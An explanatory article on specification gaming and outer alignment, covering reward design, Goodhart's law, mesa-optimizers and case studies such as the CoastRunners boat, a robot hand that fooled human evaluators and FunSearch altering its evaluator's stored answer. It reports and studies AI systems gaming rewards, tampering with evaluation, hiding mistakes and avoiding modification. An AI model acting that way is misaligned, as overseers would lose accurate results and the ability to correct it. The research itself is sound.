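# Specification gaming and outer alignment: definitions and relationship

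## What are the intended goal, the specified objective and the learned behaviour?

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that satisfies its objective as literally specified but not as intended. Outer alignment is the problem of giving a system an objective that matches what its designers want. Both terms come from AI alignment, the research field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. Both depend on distinguishing three things that ordinary talk of a system's "goal" tends to blur: what people want from the system (the intended goal), the criterion they use to train it (the specified objective), and what the trained system does (its learned behaviour).

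The intended goal, the specified objective and the learned behaviour can differ because designers of modern AI systems write a way of scoring behaviour rather than writing out the behaviour line by line. A training algorithm then searches for a system that scores well.

### Scores, policies and returns

In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) describe training as gradually adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, to improve its value on an objective function. If the function measures error, so that low values are good, researchers usually call it a loss function. For example, a program that picks out the picture tiles containing a traffic light might have a loss function that counts its mistakes. If high values are good, researchers usually call the objective function a reward function, which differs from a loss function in little more than its sign.

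Reward functions are part of reinforcement learning, in which a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018, chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*), uses the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot's battery is either high or low. At each step the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also go home to recharge. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation, such as "search when the battery is high and go home when it is low". The reward function assigns a number to each outcome, here +1 for each can and −3 each time the battery runs out and someone has to rescue the robot.

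The agent's task is to do well over the long run, which is measured by the return. In the simplest case, the return is the sum of the rewards: G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ. A robot that collects five cans in an afternoon and needs one rescue has a return of 2. For tasks with no natural end, later rewards usually count for less: G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. The return depends partly on luck, since a low battery may or may not last through another search. A policy's expected return is its average return over all the ways things could go. An optimal policy has an expected return at least as high as any other policy's from every starting situation.

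"Optimal" here means optimal according to the reward function, and in the soda-can robot example, changing one number in that function can change which behaviour is optimal. In Sutton and Barto's model, a rescued robot has a full battery one step later, exactly like a robot that drove home. If the designer forgets the −3 penalty for being rescued, the model's equations imply that driving home is never the best choice, as long as a search on a low battery has some chance of ending with cans and not a dead battery. Searching might turn up cans, and if the battery dies, the robot is carried back and recharged without a penalty. The designer presumably did not want a robot that relies on being carried around the office, but the amended reward function does not discourage this.

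Sutton and Barto similarly warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces as well as for winning might find a way to take pieces even if that means losing the game. They advise designers to reward the result and leave the method to the agent.

That advice assumes that somebody can write the result down, but nobody has a formula for a good summary or a graceful backflip. Developers can instead use a reward model, a second learned system that predicts how people would judge a piece of behaviour and supplies those predictions as the reward. Rudner and Toner cite an experiment in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from hundreds of human judgements, each a choice between two videos. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) explain in *Alignment of Language Agents* that reward models let agents learn tasks that a person can evaluate but cannot demonstrate. However, the specified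 objective is then also learned, and can inherit mistakes from both the people who gave the judgements and the model fitted to them.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system trained on and the ones it meets later. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, Alice wants video calls. The assistant's training did little to distinguish "book a restaurant" from "arrange the meeting wherever Alice prefers", because the two instructions had always led to the same bookings. An agent can also cause a shift by succeeding. In one of the paper's experiments, agents trained on very short games, during which monsters were almost always around. In longer games, the agents often destroyed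 all the monsters, which put them in a situation they had rarely seen in training.

### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

In September 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published a scheme that gives each of the three "goals" its own name. It appeared in the first post on the company's safety research blog, which Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced on the forum LessWrong. The post sorts safety problems into specification (defining what the system is for), robustness (keeping it working under unexpected conditions) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it). Its treatment of specification has three levels:

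- The ideal specification, or "wishes", is a hypothetical description of a system that does exactly what its designers want. It corresponds to the intended goal.
- The design specification, or "blueprint", is what the designers use to build the system, such as a reward function. It corresponds to the specified objective.
- The revealed specification, or "behaviour", is the description that best fits what the finished system does.

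Rudner and Toner illustrate the first two levels with a robot that has to move a mug. The intended goal is for the robot to move the mug from one place to another within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The specified objective might be a formula that rewards the robot for keeping its distance from other objects and penalizes it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong spot. This formula accounts for breakage only indirectly, through the robot's distance from other objects.

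The scheme also works for people, and Rudner and Toner apply it to compulsory staff training. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article about badly drafted legal rules, applies it to an agent that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners.

| | Staff training | CoastRunners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal specification | Employees understand the topic better | Win the race |
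| Design specification | Employees attend a session once a year | Score as many points as possible |
| Revealed specification | Employees sit through the session and mostly ignore it | Drive in circles collecting power-ups, crash into other boats, never finish |

The levels are less tidy than they look in the table. Kenton and colleagues point out that somebody has to decide whose wishes count (one user's, a company's or all of humanity's) and what a wish is, since a person's instructions, choices and well-being can conflict. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that existing approaches assume a person with fixed and consistent preferences. People often lack such preferences, and then there may be no single ideal specification for a blueprint to match.

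Kenton and colleagues use "specification" broadly, to include the training environment and the training algorithm as well as the reward function. The specified objective is narrower, covering only the reward function, loss function or other training criterion. The distinction matters for a case that Rudner and Toner mention, in which simulated robots exploited bugs in a physics simulator to "wiggle" up walls. The bug is a flaw in the specification in the broad sense, but the reward function itself might be reasonable, with the fault lying in the simulator.

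The accounts differ on what the third level, behaviour, is. For Rudner and Toner, the revealed specification is the observed behaviour. For Shah and colleagues, it is the objective that best describes what happens, which is easier to compare with the other two levels but harder to identify. They count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the system represents the goal internally. Several goals can pass this test. Before the pandemic, Alice's assistant was consistent with both "book restaurants" and "follow Alice's preferences", so there was no fact about which goal its bookings revealed. "Learned behaviour" is the safer term because it does not presuppose that the system has one definite goal.

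### The two gaps

The specified objective can fail to match the intended goal, as it did in CoastRunners, where scoring points was a proxy for winning. The learned behaviour can also fail to match the specified objective.

Practically every reward function differs from what its designers want, if only because it leaves things out. Whether a difference between the intended goal and the specified objective matters depends on the behaviour that the objective ends up favouring. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a difference alone does not establish a consequential defect, and instead considers which policies would be acceptable by human and safety criteria. Two exercises in Sutton and Barto's chapter support this. Adding 2 to every reward in a task that never ends raises the expected discounted return of every policy by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the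 same. In a maze where the agent gets −1 for each step before it escapes, the same change gives it +1 per step, and its best policy is then to stay in the maze.

How much damage a mismatch does also depends on how hard something optimizes. Goodhart's law says that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, trace the law to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that a pattern in the statistics is liable to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". They distinguish four mechanisms, the simplest of which can occur without anyone trying to game the measure. It arises when the measure is the true value plus random noise, as an exam mark is ability plus luck. Whoever selects the highest marks selects for luck as well as ability. If ability and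 luck are independent and follow bell curves around zero with the same spread, a candidate with a mark of 4 has an expected ability of only 2.

With that mechanism, optimizing the proxy achieves less than hoped, but higher marks still mean more ability on average. The other three can be worse. Optimization can push into extreme conditions where the old relationship no longer holds, just as a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Somebody can intervene on the measure directly, like a teacher who changes the grades. Or another party with its own aims can exploit the measure, as in the (possibly apocryphal) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. So the same blueprint may look fine with a weak optimizer and fail badly with a strong one.

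Learned behaviour can differ from the specified objective for more than one reason. A reward function influences the trained system only through the situations that came up in training, so a system can earn full reward there and still do something else after a distribution shift. If it competently pursues a wrong goal even though its training feedback was correct, Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The system can also stop acting competently. When Shah and colleagues flipped one agent's view of the world upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Its behaviour no longer matched the specified objective, but it wasn't pursuing a different goal either.

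The word "misspecification" does not reliably distinguish these cases. Kenton and colleagues use it for a mismatch between the intended goal and the specified objective. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses it whenever the behaviour diverges from the intended goal, whatever the cause. When Alice's assistant insists on restaurants in a pandemic, it is misspecified in the second sense, but not in the first if the training objective was right.

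Outer alignment means closing the gap between the intended goal (the wishes) and the specified objective (the blueprint). It concerns objectives, so a designer could in principle ask whether a reward function is outer aligned before training anything with it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), also at DeepMind, define specification gaming as a behaviour of a system. Their example is a student who copies the right answers from a classmate because the reward is for doing well on the homework, not for learning the material. The student's copying is specification gaming, and the marking scheme is the flawed objective that rewards it. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, tells a version of the King Midas story with the same two elements, in which the king words his wish badly and the genie carries it out to the letter.

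Researchers have often written as if outer misalignment and specification gaming were the same thing. Shah and colleagues, for example, write that when the specified objective departs from the intended goal, the result is "*outer misalignment* or specification gaming". But the first term names a problem with objectives and the second names a kind of behaviour, so they may not refer to the same thing.

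## What is specification gaming?

"Specification gaming" now refers to a kind of behaviour, but its older synonym, "reward hacking", originally came closer to meaning a fault in the objective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed five research problems about accidents in machine learning and traced two of them to designers who write down the wrong objective function. One was reward hacking, in which the function allows an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". The other was negative side effects, in which the function ignores something that people care about.

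"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates reward hacking and side effects with a fictional robot that cleans an office. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can hack the reward by shutting its eyes or covering the mess with something opaque. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. A side effect is damage the robot does while completing its task. For example, a robot rewarded for carrying a box across the room may deliver the box but knock over a vase on the way.

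Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking has general causes beyond the mistakes of individual designers. A robot cannot observe a whole office, so its reward has to depend on what its sensors detect. A reward for something abstract may need a learned model, which can make mistakes. More complicated systems have more bugs for an agent to exploit. Goodhart's law is another cause. The amount of bleach a robot uses may be a fair guide to how much it cleans, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Some measures reinforce themselves, as when an advertising system prints popular ads in larger type, which makes them more popular. Finally, a physical device has to compute the reward, and a capable enough agent could interfere with it.

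Most earlier work on the problem was theoretical, though there were some real cases. In one, an evolutionary algorithm (a program that repeatedly makes random changes and keeps the best results) was supposed to produce a circuit that keeps time. It instead produced a radio that picked up a regular signal from a nearby computer.

### A list and a definition

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, gathered about 30 such cases into one list, many of them from earlier lists by other people, and announced it in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She defined specification gaming as a behavior in which a system finds a solution that meets the stated objective to the letter but does not solve the problem as the designer intended. This definition covered both reinforcement learning agents and evolutionary algorithms, which have "fitness functions" instead of rewards.

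Krakovna called the category "somewhat vague" and required its entries to be "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". If a robot is rewarded for walking but falls over whenever it tries, it has failed at the task but has not gamed the reward, because it also scores badly.

She found that the length of the list mattered in arguments. People who hear about one case tend to reply that the designer could just close the loophole, and any one loophole can look obvious in hindsight. That reply is harder to make when there are fifty cases. The list is weaker evidence of how often gaming happens, because people contribute the cases that surprised them and nobody counts the training runs where nothing odd happened.

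By April 2020 the list had about 60 entries, and Krakovna and colleagues published what has become the standard definition. A system games a specification when its behaviour "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Applying this definition requires someone who knows what the designer intended and can see what the system did, although the wording does not mention such a person.

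An example from the dungeon game NetHack shows why it matters how success is judged. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Earlier methods had often failed, but the game's automatic check recorded success in 40% of this agent's attempts. When the researchers looked at how it played, they found that it stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations. While the player hallucinates, the game keeps redrawing every monster as a different one, and often one eventually looked like the Oracle, which the check counted as success. The researchers could not have discovered this from the success rate alone.

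The definition does not depend on what the system knows or wants. An agent that has never had information about the designer's intent can still game a specification, so words like "cheating" describe how the result looks to people rather than what happened inside the agent.

It is less clear whether the definition covers side effects. The robot that breaks the vase while moving the box across the room has satisfied its literal objective, but whether it has achieved the intended outcome depends on whether that outcome includes leaving everything unbroken. Amodei and colleagues treated side effects and reward hacking as separate problems, but under the 2020 wording, whether a side effect counts as specification gaming depends on how the intent is described.

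### The brick, the boat and the robot hand

Krakovna and colleagues' first example involves a robot arm and two Lego bricks. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one brick and stack it on the other. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the agent made no progress, because random movements almost never produce one. They therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, a technique called reward shaping. In the published version, the agent can earn 0.125 for having its fingers around the first brick, 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for having the bricks stacked. It earns these amounts again at every time step while the condition holds.

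Popov and colleagues write that meeting the 3-centimetre condition "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But while designing the reward, they found an agent that earned the grasping reward without grasping. They had measured the brick's height from the wrong point, its bottom face, so the agent earned the reward by flipping the brick over, which put that face on top.

The missing criterion was that the brick should be the right way up. Krakovna and colleagues add that a fuller description of a stack would also require the bottom face of the first brick to line up with the top face of the second. The grasping reward was a fixed amount for passing a height threshold, so extra height added nothing to it. Their post instead describes the reward as if it grew with the height of the bottom face. If it had, the agent would have done better still by balancing the upturned brick on top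 of the other one.

Flipping was much easier to find than stacking, but it was probably not the best policy even under the reward as written. An attempt lasts 150 steps, so with the published values a flipped brick earns at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5. Agents that stacked the bricks reliably had average returns above 100. In another failure from the same project, the agent held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began.

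In the boat race CoastRunners, the unintended behaviour scored higher than the intended one. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course, as OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to reach them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course in the normal way. The reward had no term for finishing or for getting closer to the finish.

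Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as another case of reward shaping, and note that shaping can change which policy is optimal unless it is "potential-based". In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every situation a number Φ, such as the distance the boat has covered along the course, and pays the agent for each change in that number. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the payments over n steps add up to

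(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φₙ − Φₙ₋₁) = Φₙ − Φ₀.

In that case, a boat that circles back to where it started gets no net reward from the shaping, however many laps it does, whereas targets that reappear give it more reward on every lap.

The layout of the track mattered too. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have gone in circles if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon. The same scoring rule might have been harmless on another course, so a designer cannot tell whether a reward is safe from the reward function alone.

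One response to both cases is to train a reward model on people's judgements instead of writing the reward by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that about 900 choices between video clips, which took a person less than an hour, produced a more elegant backflip than a reward function the researchers had spent two hours writing.

It worked less well for a simulated robot hand that had to grasp an object. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the evaluators as if it were holding the object. The evaluators knew what they wanted, but they saw the scene from one angle and couldn't judge depth, so they couldn't check whether the hand was touching the object. As a result, their choices rewarded the appearance of a grasp. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make distances easier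 to estimate.

In this case the people who supplied the reward also knew the intent, but recognizing the behaviour as gaming required a better view than they had. This suggests that human feedback moves the problem from writing down a goal to seeing whether the agent has met it.

### A success or a failure?

Krakovna and colleagues point out that the same behaviour can look good or bad depending on what the researcher is working on. Researchers who develop reinforcement learning algorithms want agents that achieve whatever objective they are given. In the Atari games they often use as tests, it does not matter whether the agent wins through a loophole. Finding one is even a good sign, since it shows that the algorithm can search well. A loophole is a problem, however, for someone who needs the agent to complete the intended task, such as stacking bricks. On this account, the algorithm works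 as intended and the fault lies in the design of the reward or of some other part of the task.

They also predict that specifying tasks correctly will matter more as algorithms improve, because a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a worse one would have missed. The NetHack agent fits this prediction. Agents built with earlier methods had not found the hallucination trick, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored the game more deeply.

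The prediction does not hold for every hack, though. *AI Finds A Way* also describes agents that OpenAI trained to play Minecraft. A glitch let the agents make an item appear in their inventory without crafting it, and the reward function counted this as success. Agents that started from a general model of human play got stuck on the glitch, because they could not use a nonexistent crafting table to make the next tool. Agents that started from a model of the first few minutes of human games, in which players make basic tools properly, did not get stuck. Real tools lead to larger rewards later, so an agent that knows how to use them gets less reward overall if it takes the shortcut.

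Judging by the published rewards, flipping the brick was a shortcut of this kind, and better training could have led the agent to abandon it. The boat's circling was different because it earned more reward than finishing the race, so a better algorithm would only have circled more efficiently.

The 2020 post uses "task specification" to cover the reward function, any auxiliary rewards and the training environment, so it attributes gaming to several causes. Shaping rewards can be badly designed, as with the boat, or the description of the final outcome can omit criteria, as with the brick. A learned reward model can be inaccurate, as with the robot hand. The environment can also contain bugs, which one simulated robot exploited by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground instead of learning to walk.

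Krakovna and colleagues argue that the problem behind simulator bugs can also affect real-world systems, because it is a false assumption that the designer never noticed making. They imagine a system that manages city traffic, whose designers assume that the routing software has no security holes. Nobody would think to write that assumption down, and an agent that found such a hole could exploit it.

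This broad usage weakens the claim that misspecification causes gaming. If the environment is part of the specification, almost anything that lets an agent succeed in an unintended way is a flaw in the specification by definition. The claim is more informative if it is only about the reward function, but then the sliding robot may be a counterexample.

### Move 37

When the specification is right, the same search for unexpected solutions can produce results people welcome. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. David Silver, one of the program's developers, says in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint that Go players learn to play this kind of move on the third or fourth line of the board. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. Some players thought the person placing the stones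 had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game, and players have since come to see it as reasonable.

Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 at one end of a spectrum and the flipped brick at the other, and they admit that they have no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution. The difference is whether people accept the solution as what they wanted once they have seen it. Both solutions were surprising, and an algorithm found each by searching for whatever scored well, so neither surprise nor the search process distinguishes them.

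This is easy to decide for Go, because the goal is to win by the rules and the rules are complete. It was harder in an experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, in which researchers trained a controller for a fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold extremely hot gas in place. The controller amazed the physicists who ran the reactor by keeping the gas stable for two seconds. But it did this partly with coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy and asked the researchers not to use it again. The researchers retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it still learned to control the gas.

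The controller's first solution was original and worked on a real reactor, but it broke a requirement so obvious to the physicists that nobody had written it down. People could reasonably place it at either end of the spectrum. Whether a behaviour counts as gaming can therefore depend on parts of the intended goal that people state only after a system has violated them.

### Reward gaming and reward tampering

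Krakovna used her list to separate two problems that had both been called "reward hacking". In reward gaming, the reward function is badly designed. In reward tampering, the design may be fine, but the reward function is implemented incorrectly or is embedded in the environment, where the agent can affect it. The boat is an example of reward gaming because the game awarded points exactly according to its rules.

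Krakovna's example of tampering is an agent that played the arcade game Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. The agent found a bug that makes the platforms blink and gives the player millions of points, though no designer had chosen to reward this. At the time, she knew of no real case in which an agent had gained control of the channel that delivers its reward, and she thought this was probably because agents could take too few kinds of action.

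Many people would now use "tampering" only for that last kind of case, in which an agent obtains reward by changing how it is computed, stored or delivered. The Qbert agent set off a bug in the game but did not rewrite anything, so its behavior fits Krakovna's wider sense better than the narrow one. A more recent case, from DeepMind's FunSearch, fits both. In FunSearch, a language model writes programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch had found where the correct answer used by the evaluator was stored in memory, and had altered that memory to make the answer easier to match.

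The 2020 post counts tampering as part of specification gaming. It lists three challenges: capturing what people mean by a task in a reward function, avoiding mistaken assumptions about the setting, and avoiding reward tampering. Its example of tampering is the imaginary traffic system, which earns reward for satisfying its users. The system can give users good directions, or it can nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Both earn high reward, but the second does so by changing the preferences the system was supposed to serve.

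One reader of the post asked why the other two challenges would matter if a reward function captured what people mean. Krakovna replied that someone would still have to implement it with correct assumptions about the environment and keep the agent from interfering with it. If she is right, specification gaming includes cases where people have the right idea of the reward but implement it incorrectly or fail to stop the agent from interfering with it.

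### Flawed rewards and loose environments

*AI Finds A Way*, co-written by Krakovna, appeared in August 2026 and is the most recent overview of the category. It collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems. Researchers shared 16 of them for the first time, and the rest come from interviews, publications and other public descriptions. The collection mostly leaves out tests designed to see whether a model will misbehave, so in most cases the researchers were working on something else when they found the behaviour. This makes the accounts better evidence that gaming arises unprompted, though they are still a selection of memorable cases.

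Dharna and colleagues treat "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms, although *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) had already given the first term a formal definition. They also apply the terms beyond reinforcement learning. One of their examples is CycleGAN, an image system that had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then reconstruct the original photographs from the maps. A map has too little detail for that. The system learned to hide the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see, so it could restore black dots on a white roof from a patch of map that looked plain grey. Language models can also game the instructions in a prompt, which need not involve a training reward.

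The collection sorts its cases of reward hacking into two groups. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the usual fix is to change what earns reward. In the second, the reward may be reasonable but the environment has too few constraints, and the usual fix is to correct a bug or enforce a rule the designers had left unstated.

Both groups include agents from the same set of tests, in which teams fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. In one version, the agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some units' shields grow back, so instead of destroying those units, the agents let the shields recover and then shot at them again. This is a clear case of a flawed reward. In another version, without the extra rewards for damage, the agents learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI, which was quite good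 at fighting, then took over. The reward rose steadily, and the researchers thought training was going well.

Dharna and colleagues put the runaway agents in the group with loose environments because the researchers solved the problem by changing what happens at the boundary. They add that the case would have gone in the group with flawed rewards if the researchers had instead penalized agents for letting the built-in AI take over. A game of hide-and-seek was just as hard to classify. The hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever across a playing area with no edges. The researchers then added walls around the area and a penalty for leaving it, which changed both the environment and the reward.

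The paper calls the boundary between the groups "fuzzy" because rewards and environments together specify a task. Its two examples suggest a stronger claim, that the group a case belongs to depends on how the researchers choose to repair it. The agents that ran off the battlefield would have done the same thing whichever repair the researchers chose, but the case would have been grouped differently. The grouping helps a designer decide what to fix, but it cannot establish whether the original reward function was wrong.

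## What is outer alignment?

Outer alignment is about whether a reward function was the right one to train on. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). The paper is mostly about a different problem, which arises when a trained system has an objective of its own, and it introduces outer alignment mainly for contrast.

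### The base objective and the mesa-objective

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. The definition depends on how the system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because the search was done by the person who designed it.

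A training algorithm is an optimizer, because it searches through possible settings of a model's parameters. The model it produces can also be an optimizer, though it usually isn't. For example, a neural network might predict the results of several plans and choose the one with the best predicted result. In that case, the training algorithm is called the base optimizer and the trained model is called the mesa-optimizer. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word for "below" and is the opposite of "meta".

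The base objective is the criterion that the training algorithm uses to choose between models, so it is the same as the specified objective. In reinforcement learning, it is generally the expected return. The mesa-objective is the criterion that the model uses to choose between its own outputs. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion the training algorithm found that did well in training.

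The paper's example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The base objective pays 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. An alternative objective pays 1 if the agent reaches something red and 0 otherwise. During training the two always agree. They separate in a new maze where the doors are blue and some red objects are not doors:

| What the agent reaches | Base objective (doors) | Alternative (red things) |
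| --- | --- | --- |
| A red door, in training | 1 | 1 |
| A blue door, in the new maze | 1 | 0 |
| A red object that is not a door, in the new maze | 0 | 1 |

An agent that reliably goes to the blue doors is "robustly aligned" with the base objective. An agent that reliably goes to the red objects is "pseudo-aligned" because its goal matches the base objective on the training data but not everywhere. It still navigates well, but to the wrong destination.

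Hubinger and colleagues describe the inner alignment problem as closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective, and the outer alignment problem as closing the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intended goal. Others, including markovial, Pace and Dakara in *Outer Alignment*, also call the outer alignment problem "the reward misspecification problem". The names "inner" and "outer" reflect where each gap lies, since the mesa-objective and the base objective both belong to the machine learning system, while the intended goal belongs to people outside it.

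In the maze, outer alignment depends on whether the programmers wanted the agent to reach doors. Suppose they wanted it to leave the building, and some doors open onto cupboards. Then the base objective is wrong even if the agent adopts it perfectly. If they did want it to reach doors, the base objective is right even if the agent chases red objects.

The inner problem, as the 2019 paper defines it, exists only if the model is an optimizer. Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that he had no idea how often trained networks are optimizers, but guessed that most systems of the time were not. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level. He suspected that the agents ran mostly on heuristics that training had selected because they led to wins, even though the agents looked as if they were trying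 to win.

For systems like this, the paper has a looser term, the behavioural objective, which is the objective a system's behaviour appears to optimize. More formally, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning (inferring a reward function from behaviour) would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective in this sense, which is to behave like a bottle cap, but knowing this isn't useful.

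Outer alignment concerns the match between the base objective and the intended goal, so it is an issue regardless of whether the trained model is a planner, a bundle of heuristics or something else.

### When does a loss function match a goal?

The 2019 paper defines outer alignment as aligning the specified loss function with the intended goal. In 2020 Hubinger wrote that this was not well defined, because it was unclear what would make a loss function "aligned" with anything. Suppose people want to maximize some quantity U. One could require the loss to be exactly a − bU, where a and b are constants and b is positive, so that a lower loss always means more U. Hubinger thought this standard was probably almost impossible to meet. It also seems stricter than necessary, since a loss function can misstate how much better one model is than another and still give the better model a lower loss.

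He also asked whether it makes sense to judge a loss function on its own. People care whether the trained model is safe, which also depends on the model's architecture and on the training process's inductive biases, which are its tendencies to favour some solutions over others that score equally well. One could call a loss function aligned if training on it with a particular method produces a safe model, but it would then be aligned only with respect to that method.

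Hubinger studies loss functions separately because they tend to outlast the methods used with them. Researchers have kept the objective of classifying images correctly for many years while replacing plain convolutional networks with better designs. If someone found an aligned loss function, it might also stay useful as methods change.

He therefore proposed a definition that mentions only the loss function and the models that do best on it. Let a model be a function M: X → Y, which takes inputs in X to outputs in Y. Let L be a loss function, which gives each model a number, and let l\* be the lowest value that L can take:

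l\* = min L(M), over all models M.

Then L is *outer aligned at optimum* if, for every M such that L(M) = l\*, M is trying to do what we want.

The word "every" makes this definition strict, because many models may score perfectly on a loss function and a single bad one disqualifies it. In CoastRunners, for example, the circling boat scored more than any boat could by finishing the race normally, so a policy that simply races to the finish cannot have the highest possible score. If the intended goal is to win the race, the game's score is not outer aligned at optimum.

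In the red-door maze, whether the loss is outer aligned at optimum depends on which mazes it covers. Let L(M) be the share of mazes in which M fails to reach a door. If L covers only mazes with red doors, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things both have a loss of 0. L is then not outer aligned at optimum, because an agent with the wrong goal can achieve the lowest possible loss. If L also covers mazes with blue doors and red decoys, the red-seeking agent's loss rises above 0, so that agent no longer prevents L from being outer aligned at optimum. Under the 2019 definitions, the red-seeking agent was a case of inner misalignment. The new definition preserves that classification only if the loss covers more than the training data.

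One reader asked why the definition includes the word "trying", since a model that performs optimally would presumably do what people want. Hubinger's answer depends on imitative amplification, the training method he most wanted to defend. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a process in which a person answers questions with a model's help and the model learns to imitate those answers. The process then repeats with the improved model. In the limit, a perfect imitator would answer as an enormous tree of people would if they could all consult one another. It would also make the honest mistakes that people make, but Hubinger still wanted to call it aligned.

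With imitation, we can at least describe a model that scores perfectly and argue about whether it would be safe. If a model instead learns to produce answers that a person approves of, nobody knows what the highest-scoring answers look like, and people can be persuaded to approve of bad ones. Hubinger had the same concern about training two models to debate in front of a human judge, since false claims can be easier to argue for than true ones. He showed only that it is hard to tell whether these methods meet the definition.

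*An overview of 11 proposals* also puts the definition in plain words: if we got a model that was trying to optimize the given loss or reward, would we like that model? This version is easier to remember but not quite equivalent. The formal definition covers every model with a perfect score, whatever the model is trying to do. The plain version is about a model that is trying to get a good score, and such a model might prefer to change how its score is computed. So even if every model with a perfect score on a loss function were harmless in theory, that loss function could still be a bad thing for a capable system to pursue.

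### Why look at the optimum?

Hubinger defines outer alignment by models that reach a perfect loss, even though no practical training run produces them, because of Goodhart's law. A loss function that works well with today's methods may stop being a good guide once better methods push the loss lower.

If every model that scores perfectly on a loss function is trying to do what people want, the loss function is still a good guide even when it is optimized to the extreme. In Hubinger's view, this almost entirely rules out two of the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant describe: the relationship between measure and goal breaking down in extreme conditions, and somebody intervening on the measure directly. Random noise and adversaries could still cause problems before a model reaches the optimum, but not after.

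This is an advantage, but a limited one, because the definition sets no condition on models that are close to the optimum. Imagine a loss function that gives 0 only to a model that answers every question honestly and correctly, 0.02 to an honest model that makes occasional mistakes, and 0.01 to a model that makes more mistakes but hides most of them. This loss function is outer aligned at optimum, but a training run that lowered the loss from 0.02 to 0.01 could replace an honest model with a deceptive one.

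Hubinger wrote that outer alignment makes it "a lot harder for Goodhart's Law to bite you" but is not a guarantee. Before training reaches the optimum, a model may still be pursuing a proxy, or it may be doing well in training only to avoid being changed.

### How outer alignment fits with the other kinds

By November 2020, researchers were using "inner alignment" in two senses. The 2019 definition concerns the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent* contrasts this with a definition that seemed to be more common, in which inner alignment fails "when your capabilities generalize but your objective does not". The second sense came from the intuition that inner and outer alignment together should be enough to make an optimizer try to do what people want.

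That month Hubinger published new definitions in response to the confusion. He kept "inner alignment" for the narrow sense and called the broader one "objective robustness".

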